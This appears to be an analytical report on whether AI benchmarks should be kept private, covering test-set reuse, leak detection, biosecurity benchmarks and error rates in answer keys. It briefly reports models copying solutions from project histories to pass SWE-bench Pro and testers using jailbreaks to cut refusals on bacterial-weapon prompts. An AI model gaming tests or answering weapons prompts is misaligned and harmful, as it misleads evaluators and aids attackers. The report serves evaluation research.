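In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used random data to show that reusing a test set can inflate scores. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst looked for features that appeared to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. Its accuracy on the reused test set was over 63%. This is a severe case because the analyst saw how each feature performed on the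 test set, and a developer that receives only a few total scores learns far less.

The table below shows how the error scales with the number of versions, $k$, and the number of items, $n$, ignoring constants. It draws on Blum and Hardt's results and on *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014). The last column shows how much the error increases when a developer goes from 27 versions to 2,700 on the same test.

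| How the developer uses the test | Growth of the error | From 27 to 2,700 versions |
|---|---|---|
| All versions fixed before any scoring | $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ | 1.5 times |
| Each version may depend on earlier scores | $\sqrt{k/n}$ under attack | 10 times |
| The same, but the evaluator uses the Ladder | at most $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$ | 1.3 times |

Blum and Hardt's Ladder method releases less information. The evaluator announces a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. This hides small random changes in the score, so the developer can't build on them. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

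The Ladder's guarantee is not much use for a small test. With 322 items and 27 versions, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of more than 40 points. That is the worst case, and the Ladder's actual error was small in their simulated attack on 4,000 items. A developer could also get around the margin by testing through several teams or accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed to keep the error down then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

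Dwork and colleagues' 2015 method, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst can learn from a holdout set. The analyst works freely on a training set and submits a result. If the holdout score is close to that result, the method only confirms it. Otherwise, the method returns the holdout score with random noise added. This prevented overfitting in the random-data experiment, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points. That error may be too large for an evaluator who must apply a threshold.

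Real developers may do much less damage than these limits allow. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a Kaggle contest with 1,830 submissions from 200 teams. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect already following the Ladder.

### What protection costs

SecureBio's rules against leakage, published in 2026, forbid companies to train on any part of its tests. For the private tests it runs itself, SecureBio also withholds the solutions and scoring information from companies, and it reports only summary scores so that developers can't improve a model on specific tasks. It puts canary strings in its tests, searches for tasks that may have leaked, and keeps holdouts it doesn't share outside the organization.

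A ban on training is hard to enforce because SecureBio has no general way to inspect a developer's training data, though it reserves the right to refuse or change an evaluation if the protections are inadequate. If SecureBio withholds the answer key, it has to score the test itself within the period of access the developer allows, and the developer can't check the scoring. This protection is lost when a company scores the test in-house, as Reflection did with VCT. Reporting only summary scores makes it harder for a safety team to act on a bad result, because a score of 52% doesn't show which laboratory techniques the model scored too high on.

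Evaluators can also limit how often developers test their models. ARC Prize tells companies that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and allow each company perhaps three versions at a time. Publishing every score would largely solve the problem of a company reporting only its best score out of 27, since readers could see them all. However, developers would get less feedback during training or have to publish results for models they never meant to release.

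ARC Prize also uses different sets for different risks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-2 as having 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones, which are in theory free from leakage. The 2025 competition attracted 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and its public leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private tasks during the contest. According to ARC Prize (2025), scores on the private set were released only once, after entries had closed, so competitors couldn't use them to adjust their programs. ARC Prize can protect this set well because very few parties have access to it. Leading commercial models are tested on the semi-private set, so their scores don't come from the best-protected tasks.

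A semi-private set can still provide a usable score when a developer is mistaken about which public data it trained on. Anthropic first reported training Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, then corrected its *System card* to add the public test puzzles. The correction undermined the public test score but not the 80.0% that ARC Prize measured on the semi-private puzzles, although outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it did not train on those.

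Evaluators eventually have to retire exposed items. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, which moves attention to fresh tasks but makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Producing a new version is also expensive. ARC Prize could ask members of the public to check that people can solve its puzzles, but a new edition of VCT needs virologists to write and review the questions.

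### Looking for a leak with a holdout

SecureBio regularly runs models on its holdouts and looks for mismatches with their scores on the rest of the test. If the questions are equally hard, a model that does much better on the main set has probably seen some of it. The evaluator has to decide whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A standard test divides the gap by its standard error:

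$$z = \frac{p_{\text{main}} - p_{\text{holdout}}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{main}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{holdout}}}\right)}}$$

where $p$ is the score on both sets combined. If there is no leak, $z$ exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time, so an evaluator willing to accept that rate of false alarms would investigate any higher value.

SecureBio's rules do not state the size of its holdouts, so suppose a holdout has 50 questions, the main set has 322, and the model's true score is 50%. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is 7.6 points, and the model would have to score 12.5 points higher on the main set for the gap to be flagged. If 32 questions, or 10% of the main set, had leaked and the model got 95% of them right, its score on the main set would rise by 4.5 points, and comparing it with the holdout score would reveal the leak only about 15% of the time.

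The table gives the leak needed for an 80% chance of detection under the same assumptions.

| Holdout items | Gap between the scores | Leaked items out of 322 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.9 points | about 135 |
| 100 | 14.2 points | about 102 |
| 322 | 9.8 points | about 70 |
| Unlimited | 6.9 points | about 50 |

A bigger holdout helps, but even an unlimited one would probably not reveal a leak of 30 questions, because the main set has only 322. An evaluator can do better by using a trusted older model as a control. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the older model's result from the new one's, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty, and then compares the average difference on the two sets. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error with a 50-item holdout falls from 7.6 points to 4.8. The control doesn't work if the older model also saw the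 leaked questions.

Comparing public and private scores is informative only if the two sets are equally hard, or if we know how much they differ. ARC Prize accepts a submission only if its public and semi-private scores are close enough. The allowed gap is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. Three points is very strict for a set of 120 tasks, where a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points. Unless ARC Prize has matched the tasks very closely, it would reject many honest submissions by chance.

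ARC Prize also watches whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows over time, which could mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking. But the gap will also narrow if models score close to 100% on both sets. If a developer has trained on the public tasks, as Anthropic did with ARC-AGI-1, the public score is inflated too, and a leak of semi-private tasks could raise both scores together and leave the gap unchanged.

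To test a closed model on its holdout questions, SecureBio would ordinarily have to send them to the developer's servers, and it does not explain in its rules how it avoids this. Each check done this way would expose the holdout questions to the same risk of logging as the main set. If both sets leaked, a model's scores on them could both rise, leaving no mismatch to reveal the leak.

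## Does withholding questions limit misuse?

Owners also keep tests private so that the contents don't help someone make a weapon. An attacker usually learns little from a single question, but an answer key or an ordered list of the steps in an attack could save them a lot of work.

### What an attacker could learn from a test

A question can show that specialists think a problem is important. In VCT's multiple-response format, a question also lists several possible explanations, though readers have to guess which are right. The answer key identifies the right ones, and it is more reliable than most advice an attacker could find because several experts have checked it. It would help novices like those in Active Site's trial, who would struggle to recognise a model's wrong advice.

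Some tests have no answer key. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), for example, is a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial weapons, and experts judge the responses directly. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaving out the key makes it less hazardous to name real biological warfare agents in the prompts.

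However, marking the responses creates a new hazard. In a pilot of B3, 15 experts rated one model's responses and gave 62.8% of them at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, meaning they had only minor errors. A file with the prompts, responses and ratings would be close to an answer key. B3 may start out safer than a test with a key, but each use adds to the material the evaluator has to protect.

A model's recorded answers can be hazardous even without ratings. DNA manufacturers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but not every country or company will take part. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) warn in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that publishing model output that makes a biological catastrophe easier to cause gives a blueprint to people whom screening doesn't reach.

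Test results can also point an attacker to a useful model. The model in the B3 pilot refused only about 8% of the prompts, though the testers had used jailbreaks to reduce refusals. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the model's name to avoid pointing attackers to it. They also didn't list the 124 prompts that produced the most dangerous responses.

### Why a collection can be more sensitive than its parts

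B3 came from an attempt to map a whole bacterial attack. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten biosecurity specialists helped divide the attack into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. The specialists also marked which tasks were essential and which only improved the chance of success.

The paper names the nine categories but omits the ordered list of tasks, which the team shares only with vetted users because it could serve as a step-by-step "blueprint". After an information hazard review, the team also withheld the details of four categories. Much of the underlying information is already public, but the specialists had largely done the work of finding it, deciding what matters and putting it in order, which an attacker would otherwise have to do.

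The same structure makes a test more informative. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a model fails 75% of a test's questions but correctly answers the 25% that together explain how to complete one weapons task, so its low score would understate the danger.

The same conflict arises with *ABC-Bench*, SecureBio's test of AI agents. The 2026 paper on the test recommends that tasks match the individual steps of a path to harm, so that an evaluator can estimate whether a model could help with the whole path, but it also recommends minimising information hazards.

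A simple calculation shows why the steps matter. Suppose that a project has $k$ necessary steps and that a model gives adequate help on step $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the steps are independent and the attacker has no other source of help, the chance of getting through all of them is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

A model that is 80% reliable on each of ten steps would get an attacker through all of them about 11% of the time. A model that is perfect on eight steps and useless on two would also average 80%, but an attacker relying on it would never succeed. If the attacker already knew how to do those two steps, though, the second model would be the more dangerous one. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart without knowing which questions belong to which step, which is the information an attacker would most want.

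### Four designs

The test designers in the table below differ in how closely their tests approach the dangerous task and in whom they allow to see the items.

| Test | What the items cover | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), 2024 | Proxies for hazardous knowledge, filtered before release | Anyone |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), 2025 | Dual-use virology methods, without explicitly hazardous material | Approved parties |
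| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical work with pathogens of weapons concern | SecureBio and developers with access |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), 2025 | All stages of a bacterial attack, including planning and logistics | No public release announced |

WMDP uses proxy questions, which are meant to track dangerous knowledge without containing it. Its biosecurity portion has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Nathaniel Li and colleagues also built it for work on unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Anyone can use WMDP to check whether unlearning has worked, but developers can also train on it.

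HPCT tests more directly for dangerous knowledge. Biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons, and the questions cover practical laboratory work with viruses such as influenza, coronaviruses and poxviruses. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, SecureBio sets the human baseline at 31%, above the median score of experts answering questions in their own fields. Reflection's Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models compared.

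Models also refuse more often when questions are more direct. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in HPCT and its molecular biology test. Both models scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered.

B3 is meant to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what someone could get from ordinary sources such as web search. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts from prompt writers, red-teaming exercises and existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and prompts that revealed too little about uplift, leaving 1,010. The papers on the framework and the pilot announce no public release of these prompts, so B3 combines a fairly open method with private prompts.

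### Biosecurity Data Levels

A designer could restrict each part of a test according to its hazard, rather than publishing or withholding the whole test. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes such a scheme for the data used to train biological AI models. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) are based on what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
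|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
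| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential human pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains |

BDL-0 data would have no restrictions, and controls would tighten with each level. These controls could include watermarks that trace leaked copies, logs of who opened a file, and secure environments where approved researchers run their code on the data and leave with only results that have been checked. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak.

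The proposal has some experimental support. ESM3, a protein model, performed noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model predicted unfamiliar viral sequences better after researchers fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses. But some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the experimental measurements that the proposal's upper levels mainly cover. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn dangerous skills from less restricted data.

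The levels apply to training data, not to test questions, and would fit most tests poorly. A few hundred questions would add very little to the training of a DNA model, and the risk is instead that a person learns something from a question or its answer. The framework could still affect a test that included restricted datasets, but it focuses on new data, and many tests use data that is already public.

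SecureBio's safeguard test, BioTIER, comes closer to grading test items by hazard. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 249 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for anyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that it should always answer. These categories determine who should get an answer from the model, not who may see the prompts. SecureBio shares BioTIER on request with developers and verified biosecurity researchers.

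### What proxy questions cost

Tests vary in how close their questions are to a dangerous task. ProtocolQA's are far from one, covering errors that its designers introduced into published laboratory protocols. VCT's questions draw on unwritten virology skills, while HPCT's concern pathogens with weapons potential. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) comes closer still, using biological design tasks it calls "genuinely hazardous", because tests of knowledge alone don't measure the risk from combining a language model with biological design tools.

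The further a question is from the dangerous task, the less its score reveals about that task. If scores on a proxy test and the dangerous capability have a correlation of $\rho$ across models, predicting the capability from the score by linear regression gives a typical error $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as large as predicting it without the score. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the error by 56%, but 0.7 cuts it by only 29% and 0.5 by 13%.

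The correlation for any of these tests is hard to estimate because doing so requires a trustworthy measure of the dangerous capability. In its review of 2025, SecureBio described the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question.

VCT and HPCT allow a limited comparison between a more sensitive test and a less sensitive one. GPT-5.5 scored about 30 points above the expert figure on VCT and 34 points above on HPCT. Beam scored about 30 points above the experts on both, although it answered only the text questions in VCT. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that another model roughly matched the experts on both tests. For these three models, the less sensitive test would have led to the same broad conclusion. But SecureBio developed both tests and both concern practical virology, so their agreement does not show that either predicts whether a model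 would help someone make a weapon.

Replacing a dangerous pathogen with a harmless one can distort a score in either direction. In their paper on the B3 pilot, Ackerman and colleagues compare the plague bacterium with *E. coli*. There is generally less public information about laboratory work with plague than with *E. coli*, but plenty of historical material about the use of plague as a weapon. A model could therefore do worse on laboratory questions about plague than on the same questions about *E. coli*, and better on weapons questions. A test that used only *E. coli* would not show either difference.

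Developers can also weaken a public proxy by using it to guide unlearning. A model might lose the knowledge needed to answer WMDP's questions but keep the more dangerous knowledge those questions were meant to represent.

Easy questions have also lost much of their value. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, which estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The paper found that many tasks were no longer informative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks theorised to matter for real-world risk. If those tasks are also the most sensitive, designers will find it harder to write publishable questions that distinguish between leading models.

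### The case for publishing

Epoch AI argues that benchmarks are easier to interpret than other biological risk tests because readers can usually examine example questions. A designer can get part of this benefit by publishing a sample. The company LatchBio did this with BioSecBench-Function, a set of 111 tasks in which AI agents interpret experiments on viruses, bacteria and toxins. The public can see some of the tasks and the code for building the benchmark, but access to the full set is restricted.

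*BioSecBench-Function* has a defensive purpose, because researchers in an outbreak need to know quickly whether a new variant spreads more easily or escapes existing antibodies. Wang, Xu and colleagues built the tasks from published datasets and found that the best combination of model and agent software got 50.3% of its attempts right, excluding refusals. They also describe four tasks on which agents made mistakes and explain the correct approach. These explanations help readers judge whether the marking is fair, but later models may learn the answers from the paper.

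Even a defensive test built entirely from published data can be sensitive. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's models refused 31.4% of attempts and xAI's 0.68%, but they share the breakdown by topic only with qualified partners. They also acknowledge that refusing is sometimes correct, because several tasks come from dual-use research.

Simulated data may reduce the hazard in some cases. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) tests whether agents can analyse genetic sequences for signs of a pathogen, using either public sequencing data or simulated data with a known answer. A designer who simulates the data can set the answer in advance without running a new experiment on a dangerous organism.

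Other researchers can also use published tests to build defences. *BioShield* (2026) takes some of its questions directly from WMDP for a dataset that supports a firewall, which filters dangerous requests to biological AI models. The project is at an early stage, so its benefit is unproven. B3 also drew on existing benchmarks, which would have been harder if every earlier test had been private.

Shared tests can also be useful to companies that screen DNA orders. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a workshop report, recommends making test resources as public as possible so that many communities can contribute. It makes an exception for information hazards, particularly ways to evade screening and sequences from potentially dangerous pathogens that are not on control lists.

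Publishing the method can help even when the items stay private, because outsiders can check the published numbers. B3's pilot paper gives a formula for its main risk score. Without the adjustments for novelty and the likelihood that a user would accept the response, it is

$$5S \times \frac{AC}{2}$$

where $S$ is how hazardous the response is, $A$ its accuracy and $C$ its completeness, each out of 10. This can reach 2,500, yet the paper's thresholds for concern are 55 and 70. Putting in the pilot's average ratings gives about 298, while adding the two terms instead gives about 34.5, close to the reported average of 32.8. The multiplication sign is therefore probably a misprint.

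The paper also reports that 47.6% of responses crossed a combined threshold for hazard or for accuracy and completeness, but that at least 75.9% did in each of the nine categories. These figures can't both be right if they use the same definition. Readers can find this problem without seeing the prompts, but they would need the ratings to correct it.

### Is the information already public?

A common argument for publishing these tests is that much of their content is already in the scientific literature. In their paper on the framework, Ackerman and colleagues agree that considerable information about biological weapons is available online, and that a model that merely repeats it is unlikely to change what an attacker can do. But they add that a model would provide uplift simply by finding or combining the information much faster than a person could.

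The same reasoning applies to an answer key. B3 includes prompts that met any of four criteria: the answer might not be online, it needed further analysis, it would take a long time to find, or ordinary searches gave a wrong answer. Only the first suggests that the information isn't online. For prompts that met one of the others, a checked answer could save an attacker hours of work or prevent a mistake, even if every fact in it were public. VCT is also limited to questions that a web search won't easily answer, so the argument that the information is already public is weakest for the questions that make these tests useful.

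An attacker can also question a model directly. SecureBio found that even the best-performing open-weight model refused fewer than half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. Hiding a few hundred questions does little to limit what an attacker can learn if a capable model will answer similar ones. A checked answer key would still help the attacker tell which of the model's answers were correct.

### Has a published test ever helped an attacker?

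None of the research described here reports a case in which a published test helped someone plan or carry out an attack. WMDP has been public since 2024, so the absence of a known case is some evidence against a large and immediate danger from publishing filtered proxy questions. It is little evidence about the danger of publishing answer keys or ordered lists of tasks that designers have never released.

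The lack of known plots that used a published test is also weak evidence because biological attacks are rare and investigators may not learn what an attacker read. Even if investigators had fully reconstructed ten independent plots and found that none had used a published test, the true share that did could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

There is no better evidence that withholding a test has stopped anyone. Withholding is a precaution against misuse that could be very serious, and much of the burden falls on outsiders, who can't inspect the items. The precaution is easiest to justify for answer keys, ordered task lists and rated responses. For individual questions about everyday laboratory methods, contamination is a stronger reason for secrecy than misuse, and designers could publish a small sample of these questions after retiring them from the test.

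## Which errors go unseen in a private test?

Before trusting a test, people usually ask whether its answers are right and whether its score measures what the owner claims. Anyone can check both on a public test, but outsiders have to rely on the owner's checks when the test is private. Even expert review can miss many errors, as recent audits of well-known benchmarks found.

### How wrong answers came to light

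*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an audit of physics benchmarks, separates model errors from two other causes of lost marks. In a grader error, the marking software rejects a correct answer, for instance because the model wrote the formula in an equivalent form. In a benchmark error, the question or the answer key is defective. A published score normally counts all three kinds of error as failures by the model.

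The best-documented case in biology and chemistry is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a public set of 2,500 expert-level questions. About six months after its release in January 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that an AI agent and independent specialists compared the official answers with published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

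According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. The organisers also wanted questions that leading models got wrong. This tends to select for questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong.

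Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 80% of the rest. A filter that keeps only the questions models "fail" would retain all the wrongly keyed ones and a fifth of the sound ones. Wrong keys would then make up

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 21\%$$

of the finished test. SecureBio removed questions from VCT if non-experts could answer them with a web search. That filter could have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one, if some of those people found the right answer and the key was wrong.

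More careful review doesn't always prevent errors. In coding benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automated tests run on the model's code. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix known faults in an older benchmark. Three software experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working code.

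That percentage applies only to problems that were hard for o3. The flawed ones make up about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the problems OpenAI did not audit may have flaws too.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted the advice later in 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it used an automated filter to flag 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while engineers in a separate review, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

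Flaws in a test can raise scores as well as lower them. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the 30% of tasks that were broken had all been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. OpenAI found that some tests check so little of the requested feature that incomplete code can pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

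FrontierMath is the only one of these cases that concerns a private test. Its owner, Epoch AI, kept nearly all of its 350 difficult mathematics problems unpublished, although OpenAI, which funded the work, has access to some. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

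*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, says that earlier human reviews suggested errors in only about one problem in 20. Epoch's announcements of the correction do not give that figure. If it is right, the first reviews missed most of the errors.

| Test | Who found the errors | Method | How long the errors stood | Flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology (public) | FutureHouse, an outsider | AI literature search and specialists | About 6 months | About 30% of 321, or 18% in Scale AI's own check |
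| SWE-bench Verified (public) | OpenAI, which created this version | At least six engineers per problem | About 18 months | 59.4% of 138 hard problems |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | OpenAI, as a user | Automated filter, AI agents and five engineers per task | At least 8 months | About 30% of 731 |
| FrontierMath (private) | Epoch AI, its owner | AI-assisted review, then human review | About 18 months | 42% of 350 |

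An outsider working on a public test made the quickest discovery, but four cases are too few to show that publication was the reason. SWE-bench Verified was also public, yet its flaws took as long to come out as FrontierMath's. The date of the audit may matter more than access, because AI tools for finding errors have improved. OpenAI writes that such flaws are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago.

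The benefit of publishing a test's questions is clearer once somebody has announced an error rate, because other people can check it. Scale AI could check FutureHouse's estimate of 30%, and anyone who doubts both organizations' estimates can read the questions themselves. Very few people can check Epoch's figure of 42%, or whether the corrected problems are now right.

### What wrong keys do to a threshold

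An error in the key of a dangerous-capability test can make a dangerous model look safe. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong and the model's true accuracy is $a$, then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)a + ew$$

where $w$ is the chance that the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. This is usually small, because there are many ways to be wrong.

A model that knows 90% of the answers would score at most 74% on a test with the wrong answer key for 20% of the items. It would earn 72 points by getting 90% of the correctly keyed items right, and at most 2 points on the others, where it would score only if its own mistakes happened to match the key. If the threshold for ruling out a capability were 75%, the evaluator would conclude that the capability is absent, and the developer might release the model with too little protection.

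The table shows how quickly this gets worse, assuming that the model never matches a wrong key.

| Wrong keys | Score of a model that knows 90% | True accuracy needed to score 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 78.9% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 72.0% | 93.8% |
| 30% | 63.0% | Impossible |

At the error rate that FutureHouse found, a 75% threshold would rule out every model, including one that knew all the answers.

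Wrong answer keys have less effect on a threshold based on human performance if the people took the same test. Experts who know 75% of the answers would score 60% on the test with 20% wrong keys, and the model would still beat them with 72%. VCT's expert baseline has this protection, but a fixed threshold, such as the 50% that OpenAI proposes for its protein-binding test, does not. The protection also fails if the wrong keys reflect a mistake that many experts make, because the experts would gain marks for the mistake and a better-informed model would lose marks for avoiding it.

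FrontierMath fits this pattern. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that correcting them raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. The size of the increase is less certain. Digital Applied puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after it. Epoch corrected only 12 of that tier's 50 problems and removed seven. A model that had solved about 18 of the 50 would reach 70% of the remaining 43 only if it solved all 12 corrected problems and none of its original 18 were removed. That is possible, but Digital Applied warns that its before-and-after figures come from different reports and can have wide margins of error.

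Because VCT uses all-or-nothing marking, a single mislabelled statement in the answer key spoils the whole question. If experts mislabel 2% of statements and the errors are independent, about 13% of seven-statement questions and 18% of ten-statement questions will have a wrong key.

A faulty item can at least help to expose a leak. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that had introduced it. The owner of a private test could deliberately leave a few wrong answers in the key to detect leaks, and exclude those items from the score. A model that reproduced the wrong answers would very likely have seen the key.

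### Can the owner find the errors?

Expert review inside a private project can also find errors. Epoch found and corrected its own mistakes in FrontierMath without publishing the problems. An owner also has some advantages over an outside auditor, such as being able to ask whoever wrote a question what it was meant to test.

The same case shows that an owner may take a long time to check for errors. Epoch's problems had been in use for about 18 months before the review, and outsiders had no way to find the errors during that time. Three independent reviewers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified from the start, yet it still contained dozens of broken problems. An owner's description of its review process is evidence of effort, but readers cannot infer an error rate from it.

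AI-assisted audits should help private projects, but running private items through a closed model exposes them to its developer. An audit that concentrates on items models fail, as OpenAI's did with SWE-bench Verified, will also miss wrong answer keys that match the models' own mistakes, so its corrections will tend to raise scores.

None of the sources discussed here gives a measured error rate for private biology sets. VCT probably has fewer incorrect answer keys than Humanity's Last Exam, because its questions went through double-blind review and SecureBio did not filter for questions that AI models got wrong. When Anthropic described VCT as saturated in 2025, Epoch AI replied that the best score was only 43.8% and that errors in half the questions would be implausible given this review. But Epoch also noted that the questions are so specialised that they reach the limits of expert consensus.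 Specialists who disagree about the right answers will also disagree about how many keys are wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 54% on VCT suggests that at most about 46% of the answer keys are wrong, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong set of statements by luck. The test's owner could estimate the error rate far more precisely by asking a new panel to answer a random sample of questions without seeing the key, and then investigating every disagreement. If the panel checked 60 questions and found no wrong keys, the owner could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 5%, and could publish that result without revealing anything about any question.

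### Does a high score show that a model is dangerous?

A test with an error-free answer key can still measure the wrong thing. In June 2025, Epoch reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But the tests made the risk plausible, and Epoch did not conclude that the models were safe. It thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4.

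Some of Epoch's criticisms depended on knowing what the questions were like. Epoch argued, for example, that a real attacker could look up the correct versions of the protocols altered for ProtocolQA. It also thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. It considered VCT substantially more informative than either because VCT focuses on practical knowledge.

When a test was less public, Epoch often could not tell what a score meant. For example, Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and set one threshold for concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold appeared to be 125%. This could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but the model report did not give the range of possible scores. Epoch accepted that hazardous details can justify keeping a marking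 rubric secret, but doubted that they could explain omissions like this one.

Epoch also argued that high scores are harder to interpret than low ones, and that the tests hardly cover an attacker's need for manual skill and a laboratory. It suspected that sceptics overstate how much manual skill matters, but thought that answering them would probably require trials in which people do physical laboratory work.

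Active Site's randomised trial was one of these. Its 153 participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block hazardous requests.

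The researchers had chosen those models because they performed well on biology benchmarks, including VCT and ProtocolQA. One of them was o3, which had outscored most of the virologists on VCT. Yet 5.2% of the group with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone.

The result can't rule out a real benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured the models. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

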